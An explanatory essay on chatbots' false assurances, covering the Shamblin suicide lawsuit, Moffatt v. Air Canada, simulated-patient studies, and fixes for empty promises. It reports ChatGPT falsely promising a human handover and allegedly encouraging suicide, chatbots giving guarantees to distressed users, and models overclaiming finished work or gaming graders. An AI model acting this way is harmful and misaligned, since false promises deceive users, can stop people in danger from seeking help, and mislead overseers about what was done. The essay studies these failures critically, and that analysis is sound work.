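Zane Shamblin, who had just completed a master's degree at Texas A&M University, died by suicide on 25 July 2025, aged 23. His parents are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege in The Lanier Law Firm's *Amended Complaint* (2026) that ChatGPT drew him away from his family over several months and encouraged him to end his life. CNN reporters Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera reviewed nearly 70 pages of chats from his last hours and excerpts from thousands more, and also found that ChatGPT had repeatedly encouraged him.

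In early July, after Shamblin had written about suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT told him that it was "letting a human take over from here", someone trained to support him, and asked him to "hang tight". When he asked whether it could really do that, ChatGPT said that it could not and that the message appeared automatically when a conversation became very heavy. His parents allege that it then encouraged him to keep talking to it. They also allege that on the night he died it again promised a human in five replies, and that only one of these mentioned 988, the US suicide and crisis line.

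According to the complaint, Shamblin replied to the July message by asking ChatGPT to connect him with the person it had mentioned. So he was willing, at least at that moment, to talk to somebody. Nobody knows whether he expected anyone to come on the last night. One of the family's lawyers told CNN that Shamblin was very unlikely to have called the crisis line.

His parents attribute his death to the design of the product and to everything ChatGPT wrote over those months, not only to its false promise of a human. The review by Kuznia and colleagues supports the family's account of the messages, but a court has to decide what caused his death and who is responsible.

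It is also unclear whether OpenAI or the model wrote the promise. If OpenAI programmed a fixed message for emergencies, the company gave a false assurance. If the model generated the message, it was an empty commitment like the promises of callbacks in the output of small models in the experiment by Tang and colleagues. The July message used Shamblin's first name and was mostly in lower case, like ChatGPT's other replies to him, which suggests that the model wrote it. ChatGPT's statement that the message was automatic is only weak evidence against this.

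OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the court filings. It told CNN it had updated ChatGPT's default model in early October 2025 to recognise distress better, calm such conversations and guide people towards real support. The company had consulted more than 170 mental health experts and widened access to crisis lines. The statement that Kuznia and colleagues quote does not mention the promised handover.

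### Why a false promise of help can do harm

A false statement that help is coming can be worse than no answer, because somebody who believes that an ambulance is on its way has no reason to call another one. If an assistant says that it cannot contact anybody and gives a telephone number, the user knows that she still has to call, but if it says that a person is about to take over, she has good reason to wait. A false statement that nothing can be done has a similar effect, as when Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that he could not restore his database.

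A false promise of help does this kind of harm only if the user believes it, would otherwise have looked for help, and would have found help that worked. Such harm is plausible, but none of the three cases clearly meets all these conditions. Brooks asked for proof and contacted OpenAI anyway, but its staff gave him little help. Shamblin also questioned the message, and ChatGPT told him in the same conversation that it was untrue. Small received promises of a meeting, not of help.

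Less persistent people are probably at greater risk. Somebody who accepts "I've reported this" and closes the app won't discover the mistake in a later message. But asking the assistant is a poor way to check, because when Brooks and Shamblin each asked ChatGPT whether its claim was true, it gave Brooks a false answer and Shamblin a true one.

### Assurances to simulated patients

Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense* reports that language models failed in 88% of conversations with people who showed symptoms of mental illness, after only 9.21 turns. The two figures come from different halves of an experiment that involved no patients. The article describes the failures as definitive promises such as "you are definitely fine".

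In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write 50 profiles of imaginary patients. Each profile contained a life story, a psychological weak point, a plan for the conversation and the kinds of statement that would count as a failure. GPT-5.2 then played the patients and judged the replies. Each conversation ended at the first failure or after 20 rounds.

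In the scripted version, the patient followed the plan whatever the chatbot wrote. In the adaptive version, GPT-5.2 looked for signs of weakness in each reply and chose the next message to exploit them. The table shows how often each chatbot failed and the average turn at which it failed.

| Chatbot | Scripted: failed | Scripted: turn | Adaptive: failed | Adaptive: turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 98% | 9.14 | 88% | 3.64 |
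| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 9.77 | 88% | 6.25 |
| Grok 3 | 78% | 8.69 | 88% | 4.02 |
| Average | 87.3% | 9.21 | 88% | 4.64 |

Straight Arrow combined the adaptive failure rate with the scripted number of turns. The two failure rates hardly differ on average, but the adaptive patients needed about half as many turns as the scripted ones, so a person who presses hard for reassurance may get it very early in a conversation.

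Chatbots could also fail for much more than making promises. A chatbot failed if it guaranteed that all would be well, took on the role of a doctor or case manager, presented itself as the user's main support, confirmed a harmful belief, condoned self-harm or gave direct medical advice. Guarantees made up 56.5% of the failures in the scripted version and 48.5% in the adaptive one. If each failed conversation counts once, chatbots gave a guarantee in roughly 49% and 43% of conversations. Most of these would be predictions, such as "You will definitely be fine", rather than promises of a reminder or a callback. Such a prediction is false or unfounded because nobody can know the outcome.

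One imaginary patient, closer to the cases above, had recently stopped drinking, distrusted doctors and wanted the chatbot to hold him to account in secret. Gemini agreed to a "nightly, strict, and confidential" arrangement, although it also told him that it could not start a conversation or notice a missed check-in. A man who relied on this arrangement would have no support on the nights he did not write.

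The rates are weak evidence of how often real users receive such assurances. The simulated patients were designed to push the chatbots into failing, and a single sentence was enough to count as a failure. GPT-5.2 both played the patients and marked the answers, although the researchers checked the logs for 20 of the profiles by hand. Cheng, Kang and colleagues warn against reading the results as an estimate of risk in the population. All three chatbots are also now old.

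Their clinical argument does not depend on the rates. A guarantee briefly relieves anxiety in people with panic disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder, but it makes uncertainty harder for them to bear, so they soon ask again. In every failure with the panic disorder profiles, the assistant gave a guarantee. Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and the answers did not settle the question for him either.

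### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's assurance concerns a few hundred Canadian dollars. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the lower prices the airline offers after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of their ticket date. Its reply linked to a page on the same website where Air Canada stated that passengers could not apply after travelling.

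Moffatt booked a flight from Vancouver to Toronto for the next day and booked a return flight a few days later. Moffatt applied for a refund on 17 November, well within the 90 days. In February 2023, after months of emails, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada did not refund the difference.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) treats it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which means giving someone false or misleading information through a lack of reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, that the claimant reasonably relied on the statement, and that the reliance caused a loss.

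Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because it treated part of the airline's own website as a separate legal person. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the other page. Rivers replied that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is more accurate than another. Finally, Air Canada argued that its contract terms excluded liability, but it never produced them.

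The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, for a total of $812.02. (The fares and taxes listed in the decision actually give damages of $670.88. Two mistakes of $10 in the addition both went against Moffatt.)

The basis for the amount awarded is not entirely clear. Damages are supposed to put the claimant in the position they would have been in without the false statement. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare, so without the chatbot's statement Moffatt might have stayed at home. The loss would then be the full fare minus whatever the trip was worth. Rivers awarded the difference between the full fare and the bereavement fare. That is the right amount if Moffatt would otherwise have read the correct rule and applied before flying, which seems likely, though Rivers did not spell it out.

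### How much authority the ruling has

Moffatt can enforce the award because the tribunal's order has the same effect as a court order once it is filed with the Provincial Court of British Columbia. The decision has much less authority over other cases. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision and that other judges do not have to follow it. In a message to a mailing list for lawyers, the legal scholar Steve Hedley called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) presents it as a small step from older law on automated tools.

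Air Canada also defended itself badly. It sent an employee instead of a lawyer, did not explain how its chatbot worked and did not provide the contract it relied on. A company that submitted a clear disclaimer as evidence might have won.

The chatbot may not have been a language model, because Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It could have been repeating text that someone at the airline had written. Rivers's reasoning applies either way, since he held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

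### Support bots and general assistants

Air Canada's chatbot answered questions about fares on the airline's behalf. The company knew the correct rule, could have checked the chatbot's answers against it, and could have compensated the customer for the false one. A general assistant answers questions about almost anything, and its developer often cannot know whether an answer is right. The assistant usually comes with a general warning that it makes mistakes. A court could therefore reasonably expect more of an airline whose chatbot answers questions about its refunds than of OpenAI when ChatGPT answers the same questions.

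That difference matters much less when a general assistant makes claims about itself. When ChatGPT told Brooks that it had sent his conversation to OpenAI, the claim was about OpenAI's own product and procedures, much as the chatbot's claim in Moffatt's case was about Air Canada's. Only OpenAI knows for certain whether ChatGPT has such a function. A warning that AI can make mistakes also helps little, because most readers would take it to be about facts, not about whether the assistant can contact its maker. A developer therefore has a weaker excuse when its assistant falsely says "I've reported this to our safety team" than when it makes a mistake about tax law.

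### Lawsuits against OpenAI in 2026

A lawsuit filed in California in July 2026 will test some of these distinctions. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) describes the complaint of Craddock, a bridal wear designer who paid for a ChatGPT subscription. She alleges that ChatGPT wrote defective confidentiality agreements for her, and that she sent them to manufacturers believing her designs were protected.

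Craddock had come to doubt ChatGPT's honesty, and in a conversation that lasted from midnight to 5 a.m. she asked it to sign contracts promising to tell the truth and keep her information confidential. It gave her what it presented as a binding electronic signature. She says that she relied on this and that her business suffered. She alleges negligent and intentional misrepresentation, and also breach of contract, on the theory that the chatbot's signature binds OpenAI. That theory is ambitious, because customers who know they are dealing with software normally have little reason to think it has authority to sign for the company. Her misrepresentation claim is closer to Moffatt's. OpenAI could not be reached for comment.

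Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, told the newspaper that the core question is whether AI models are more like libraries or active advisers. She expects courts to consider whether users had enough warning and used the product properly.

The Shamblin and Brooks cases take a different legal approach. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) explains that the Shamblins allege negligence and a defective and unsafe design. These theories let them rely on the whole course of the conversations without having to show that their son acted on a single false statement. According to Tech Justice Law, the Shamblin case is now part of a coordinated proceeding in the California courts, and the Shamblins are the first plaintiffs to accuse OpenAI and Altman of manslaughter.

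Some claimants never used the assistant themselves. Barnes & Thornburg's *Lawsuit Alleges AI Chatbot Engages in Unauthorized Practice of Law* describes a suit by a party to an earlier settlement, who says ChatGPT's legal help interfered with that agreement. The firm considers liability for AI tools "an open question".

Florida has also sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of deceptive practices in Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), dated 1 June. The complaint begins by disputing a statement on OpenAI's page about parental controls. The company itself gave that assurance, so the state does not have to argue about whether a chatbot's statements count as OpenAI's. These are all allegations, and OpenAI can contest them.

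### Showing that the assurance caused the loss

Moffatt had a screenshot of the assurance, bought a ticket the same day and could put a price on the loss. Few people who rely on an assistant have evidence this good. The table applies the five requirements from Moffatt's case to ChatGPT's false reports to Brooks. The comparison is rough because Brooks is suing in California, not British Columbia.

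| Requirement | Moffatt | False reports to Brooks |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Airline and customer | OpenAI and a paying subscriber |
| Untrue statement | The airline's own page contradicted it | OpenAI told Adler that the function did not exist |
| Negligence | The airline did not take reasonable care | Depends on what OpenAI knew about such claims and did about them |
| Reasonable reliance | The tribunal accepted it | Doubtful, since he asked for proof and contacted support himself |
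| Resulting loss | The difference in fare | Hard to separate from the harm he had already suffered |

Small's case is almost the reverse. She almost certainly wouldn't have gone to that beach that evening without ChatGPT's message, so the assurance clearly caused her to act. But her loss was mostly distress and time, which are hard to price, and OpenAI could argue that it was unreasonable to believe a chatbot that had told her she was 42,000 years old.

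In Shamblin's case, a court would have to consider many possible causes. He had struggled with his mental health before and was worried about work, and his parents say that ChatGPT made both worse. No one can tell from a transcript whether a real handover in July would have saved him.

Even when a false promise of help harms many people, each of them may be unable to prove it. Suppose 1,000 people in distress use an assistant, and 300 of them would contact somebody if it made no promise, but only 200 do when it falsely tells them that help is coming. Of the 800 who don't seek help, 100 would have done so without the promise, and the other 700 would not. The chance that the promise made the difference for any one of the 800 is therefore 12.5%. A claimant in a civil case like Moffatt's has to show that their claim is more likely true than not, so each of them would lose unless they had evidence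 about their own situation, such as a message asking when the promised person would arrive.

These numbers are invented, but claims about single assurances do face this problem. It is one reason cases brought by public authorities may matter more here than private ones. A state that sues over deceptive practices can usually argue that a statement was likely to mislead consumers in general, without proving what each consumer would otherwise have done.

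## What reduces false assurances and reliance on them

If an assistant promises reminders it cannot send, its operator can tell the model what the runtime allows, give the model rules for acting on that information, or check each reply before the user sees it. Tang and colleagues tested one fix of each kind on the requests and small models from their main experiment. In that experiment, 45.9% of the general assistant's replies failed when it had no tools.

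### How the three fixes work

The easiest fix is a short paragraph in the system prompt that contains only facts and no advice. For an assistant without tools, the facts are that the model runs only when the user writes, cannot act between messages, does not remember past conversations and cannot contact anyone. If there is a scheduler, the paragraph adds that the model also runs when a task it has scheduled comes due.

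A capability card also sets rules for the model. If the assistant has a scheduler, the model must call the scheduling tool in the same reply whenever the user wants something done later. It must not promise an action it has not scheduled, or write "reminder set" unless the tool has confirmed it. If no tool can do what the user wants, the model must plainly decline.

The remaining fix, detect and rewrite, changes the finished reply rather than the prompt. The study's automatic checker looks for empty commitments, unanchored promises and false action claims. If it finds one, the same model rewrites the reply, this time with a list of what the assistant can do. The new version must drop the promise or claim, explain how the user can get the result another way, and keep whatever else was useful. The checker sent back 1,711 replies, or 29.2%.

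Suppose a user writes "Remind me to pay the rent tomorrow morning", and the model would normally answer "I'll remind you tomorrow morning" without calling a tool. The table shows how each fix might change that reply. The wording is invented but follows the study's rules and examples.

| Fix | No scheduler | Scheduler that the model neglects |
|---|---|---|
| None | "I'll remind you tomorrow morning." (empty) | "I'll remind you tomorrow morning." (unanchored) |
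| Runtime facts | "I can't act after this chat. You could set an alarm on your phone." | "I'll remind you tomorrow morning." (still unanchored) |
| Capability card | "I can't send reminders. You could set an alarm on your phone." | "I can't send reminders." (a wrongful refusal) |
| Detect and rewrite | "I can't remind you tomorrow. You could set an alarm on your phone." | "No reminder is set. You could set an alarm on your phone." |

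All three fixes can give the user an honest answer when the assistant has no scheduler. She still has no reminder in any row when it does have one, although the last reply tells her so.

### What the fixes achieved

The next table gives the measured changes for the general assistant in percentage points, averaged over the four small models.

| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, scheduler | Wrongful refusals, scheduler |
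|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Detect and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

The facts reduced failures only where the truthful answer was no. When the assistant had a scheduler, the 95% confidence interval for their effect on failures ran from a two-point decrease to a two-point increase. Wrongful refusals rose slightly on average, but Gemma's rate nearly doubled, from 9.3% to 18.1%, while Qwen's fell from 15.0% to 10.9%.

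The card reduced the failure rate without tools to about 5%, but it also made models decline reminders they could have set. The refusal figures cover only requests that the scheduler can serve, about two thirds of the total. Per 100 requests of all kinds, the card removed about four failures and added about six needless refusals. That may still be a good trade, because users are more likely to set their own alarm after a refusal than after a false promise of a reminder.

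The detect-and-rewrite method did best on both counts. It added few wrongful refusals, partly because most of the failures that remained with a scheduler concerned memory and callbacks. The scheduler could not provide these, so declining was correct. With a memory tool, rewriting raised wrongful refusals by 5.0 points, probably because it replaced false claims of having saved something with honest statements that nothing was saved. The user then knows the note wasn't saved, but the assistant could have saved it.

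Promises to remember were the hardest to remove. Without tools, 82% of replies to memory requests failed, averaged over the general assistant and the support agent. The facts lowered this to 56%, the card to 28% and rewriting to 14%. The 28% failed even though the card explicitly forbids the sentence "I'll remember this next time".

These gains are probably smaller than they look. Tang and colleagues argue that the checker's errors affect the measured failure rate but not the differences between fixes, because every comparison uses the same checker. That does not hold for detect and rewrite, where the checker both selects the replies to change and grades the results. A harmless reply the checker wrongly flags counts as a failure before the rewrite and a success after it. At the study's lower bound, only 31.5% of replies without tools were real failures, so at least 11 of the 42.5 points would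 come from replies human readers had no complaint about. Failures the checker misses are also neither rewritten nor counted.

The checker is also expensive, because it uses GPT-6.1 Sol, a much larger model than the four it was checking, and has to read every reply before the user does. With the checker, the small models failed in about 3.4% of replies without tools, compared with 4.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol answering by itself. An operator who can afford to check every reply with GPT-6.1 Sol might therefore do about as well by using it to write the replies. Adding the runtime facts, which cost almost nothing, lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's own failure rate to 1.7%.

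### Why a neglected tool stays neglected

None of the fixes made the models keep more of the promises they could have kept. With the runtime facts, the share of feasible promises without a tool call rose by 6.4 points, though the interval just included zero. The facts state that the model can reach the user only through a scheduled task, but they don't include an instruction to schedule one.

The card does give that instruction, but the share hardly moved (+0.7 points). The models seem to have followed the ban on promises more readily than the order to use the tool, perhaps because declining takes one sentence, while a tool call requires a time, a message and the right format. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

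Rewriting lowered the share by 5.6 points by deleting unbacked promises, but it came too late to change the tool calls. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model itself would have to change. An operator could also try returning the flagged draft while the model can still call its tools, so that it could set the promised reminder. The study did not test this variant, which would also need a check that the reminder has the right date.

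### The developers' written rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for how their assistants should behave. OpenAI calls its Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Under the October 2025 edition, *Model Spec* (2025), an assistant should be forthright about its capabilities and actions, especially those a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential. It should summarise the side effects of its actions and offer a more detailed audit trail on request. An assistant clearly breaks this rule if it falsely claims to have done something or makes a promise it has been told it cannot keep.

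One of OpenAI's examples resembles the false promises of help made to Brooks and Shamblin. A user is frightened because someone is hanging around outside the house at night. OpenAI wants the assistant to advise calling the emergency services, and gives "I'm contacting the police for you right now" as a violation. It labels this "Overstepping", which suggests the main problem is that the assistant interfered. But if the assistant can't call the police, the greater danger is that the user won't call them either.

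OpenAI also bans white lies, such as assuring someone who has cheated on his girlfriend that she will forgive him. This ban covers the guarantees that chatbots gave to simulated patients. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can use an explicit instruction to override the rule against lying, although OpenAI warns that using a model to mislead people may violate its usage policies.

Testing is needed to find out how often a model follows a written rule. OpenAI has released a test set for its Model Spec with 596 prompts, mostly about simple everyday situations, covering 225 points. With fewer than three prompts per point on average, the set may reveal a gross failure but cannot give a useful estimate of how often a model gives any one kind of false assurance.

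The most direct rule against promises of later work is known only from a leak. The unconfirmed ChatGPT prompt reproduced as *GPT-5 Thinking* bans background work and requires the model to perform the task in its current response and be honest about failed attempts. Such leaks are easy to fake. TechBriefly's *GPT-5 system prompt leak reveals new rules* (2025) reports that users of the forum Hacker News doubted an alleged GPT-5 prompt from the same month and suggested it might be a decoy. If the leaked ban is genuine, it suited a product that could not work in the background, but in a product with scheduled tasks it would make the assistant refuse requests it could fulfil.

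Anthropic publishes the main system prompts for its Claude apps. The version of 9 November 2026, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), has no rule about background work or promises of later action, but several of its instructions limit other assurances:

- If a user is unhappy with Claude, it can mention the thumbs-down button, which sends feedback to Anthropic. The user then files the complaint herself, and Claude has no need to claim that it has passed anything on.
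- Claude should answer questions about accounts and app features by saying that it doesn't know and pointing to Anthropic's support site.
- When Claude directs someone to a crisis line, it should not make categorical claims about confidentiality or the involvement of authorities, because these vary.
- Claude should own its mistakes and work to fix them, without excessive apology.

Anthropic also describes a reminder that it can attach to a user's message to help Claude keep following its instructions as a conversation gets longer. The reminder repeats Anthropic's instructions but not the user's corrections.

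Claude reads more than the published prompt. When Willison asked about a rule he could not find there, Claude replied that its prompt continues with blocks for individual features, including memory and past chats. This is reasonable evidence, because a model can usually report what is in its context, though Anthropic would have to confirm it. Any rule about promising to remember might well be in the memory block, which outsiders can't read.

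### Tests for honest reports

The companies also test whether their models report finished work honestly, and publish results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic scores the Claude 5 models for "false completion claims" in its cards, and acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work.

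Testing has not removed the problem, since Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 models still gave many misleading reports on OverclaimBench. The tests are still useful, because a company has to measure this behaviour before it can train models to avoid it.

Training could also make false assurances more common if it rewards the wrong behaviour. Smyth and colleagues cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, can make models more sensitive to what they predict graders will reward, even at the expense of honesty. A grader that compares the model's final report with its record of tool calls could penalise false claims of a full review. Smyth and colleagues showed that this comparison is feasible for file reviews, but they used it to evaluate models, not to train them.

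A model could learn to report finished work honestly, such as its file reviews, and still falsely promise a customer a call from a colleague. Tang and colleagues' checker could test for such promises before a product is released, since it needs only the reply, the tool calls and a description of the deployment.

### Records that make a promise checkable

Another approach is to have each promise produce a record outside the conversation, so that the user can check the record and rely less on the assistant's honesty. The tools in Tang and colleagues' experiment are simulated, but the details the model must supply to each one are a good guide to what a record should contain.

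| Assurance | Record | What the user can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll remind you" | A scheduled task | The time and the message | The task may not run |
| "I'll remember" | A saved memory | The exact wording | The model may not follow it |
| "I've passed this on" | A ticket | The action requested and the due date | Staff may not act on it |
| "I've checked everything" | A log of tool calls | Which files the assistant opened | It may have seen only part of a file |

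The record of an assistant's actions has to come from the runtime, because a model can write something that looks like one. Tang and colleagues give "Ticket #123 has been created" as an example of a false action claim. A customer can confirm a ticket number in a reply only by finding the same number on the company's website or in an email from its support system. The audit trail that OpenAI asks its assistants to offer is also unreliable if the model writes it without using the runtime's record.

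Logs can also be hard to use. A long job can produce hundreds of entries, and few users will read through them. If the assistant delegates part of the work, the log may be split across several places. Smyth and colleagues had to collect the subagents' records separately to tell which files an agent had covered. Otherwise, they would have wrongly accused some agents of skipping files.

A shorter form is the claim-to-evidence ledger, which Smyth and colleagues mention as an existing line of research. It sets each claim beside the action or evidence that supports it, so a user who cares only about the payment files could check that claim alone. The runtime could do the same for a promise such as "I'll remind you at nine" by adding a link to the scheduled task, or a visible note if there is no task. The runtime has a record of which tool calls succeeded, so no model has to judge whether they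 did. A detector would still have to find the promise in the text.

### Measures aimed at the user

The measures described so far change the assistant. Others try to make people rely on it more selectively, but the evidence for them is about reliance on an assistant's answers, not its promises. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, people's reliance on a model depends on how likely they think it is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what they stand to gain or lose.

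Expressing uncertainty can change how much people rely on an AI, as several experiments cited by Ibrahim and colleagues found. This does not always improve results. In a simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, wording that better matched the model's confidence did not make people's own answers more accurate. Hedges also have to be accurate to be useful, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that reliably computing a language model's uncertainty is still difficult. It is easier to be accurate about promises, because whether a task has been scheduled is a matter of fact.

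Systems can also adapt their explanations to their confidence. In one design that Ibrahim and colleagues describe, the system explains only its best answer when it is confident and also explains the alternatives when it is not, so people have more to read only in doubtful cases. The design depends on the same confidence estimates, so a system that is confident in a wrong answer would leave out the alternatives when people most needed a reason to hesitate.

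An assistant can prompt users to think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing its own. This adds friction, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that friction affects reliance. But people who enjoy effortful thinking less tend to over-rely more, and they may also be the most likely to click past a prompt.

Friction can easily do more harm than good. If the 25-point gain from right answers and the 15-point loss from wrong ones in Shaw and Nave's first experiment held for a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, people would gain 21 points on average. A prompt that made them rely on it half as much, whether it was right or wrong, would cut the gain to 10.5 points. Even a perfect warning that removed only the harm from wrong answers would raise the gain from 21 to just 22.5 points. Such a warning is still worth having if a single mistake could be very harmful, but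 a blunt one would leave people worse off in most everyday uses.

A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer, so it can't help anyone tell the good ones from the bad. The advice experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues suggest that a label may also lower people's trust without reducing their reliance.

For promises, a targeted warning should work better than a general one. Suppose an assistant makes 100 promises and fails to keep 15. A user who heeds a general warning has to make 100 backup arrangements. If a checker did as well as the one tested against Tang and colleagues' human labels, it would flag about 20 of the promises, including 14 of the 15 that fail. The user would then make about 20 backup arrangements, and only one broken promise would have no backup. Twenty warnings are also less annoying than 100, and people probably pay more attention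 to warnings they seldom see. This estimate of the checker's performance is optimistic because half the replies in that comparison came from a group the checker had already marked as suspicious. Where failures are rarer, a larger share of its warnings would be false alarms.

Citing sources lets people check an answer, but this only helps if they open the sources. Ibrahim and colleagues count citations among the features that make a model look like an expert, so a list of references may increase reliance on a wrong answer. They give the example of lawyers who filed a court brief that cited six cases a language model had invented. Looking up the cases would have shown that they did not exist.

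Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that people have limited time and attention, and tend to accept a model's output when checking it would take too much of either. This is a reason to prefer measures that make checking quick and easy over those that only urge people to be careful. A user can open a link to the scheduled task in a second, while advice to "verify important information" leaves them to work out how. But a company that judges a measure by user ratings may still drop it, since people tend to rate agreeable replies highly and few enjoy an extra step.

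### What a user can check at once

The simplest response to a promise of later work is to ask for part of the result now. If the TechRadar editor had asked for the first ten rows of his table, he would have received either another promise or ten useful rows that he could easily compare with the photograph. If an assistant can't produce a small part of the work while the user is there, the user should assume that no work is under way until she finds a task or session that proves otherwise.

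Users can check that an assistant has set a reminder by opening the app's list of scheduled tasks and reading the date and time. For a preference, they can look at the saved memories or enter it in the settings themselves. Claude, for example, has a "user preferences" setting for tone and formatting. They can also test a preference by starting a new chat and asking for something it affects, without mentioning it. If a user prefers kilometres and the answer is in miles, the assistant either did not save the preference or did not use it.

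When an assistant claims to have checked everything, a user can quickly find large gaps by spot-checking its log. Suppose the assistant had 100 files to review and skipped half of them. If the user picks five at random and looks for them in the log, there is a 97% chance that at least one is missing. If the assistant skipped only five files, the chance falls to 23%, so for anything important the user should search for every file name. The assistant may still have left most of a logged file unread, and the only remedy is for the user to read the important files herself.

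A user with an important report or complaint should contact the company directly through its support page, by email or by phone, even if the assistant says it has already done so. At worst, the company receives the message twice. The user should ask for a reference number and a date for the reply, and keep a screenshot of what the assistant said, as Moffatt did with Air Canada. Someone in danger should call the emergency services or a crisis line without waiting for anyone the assistant has promised to send.
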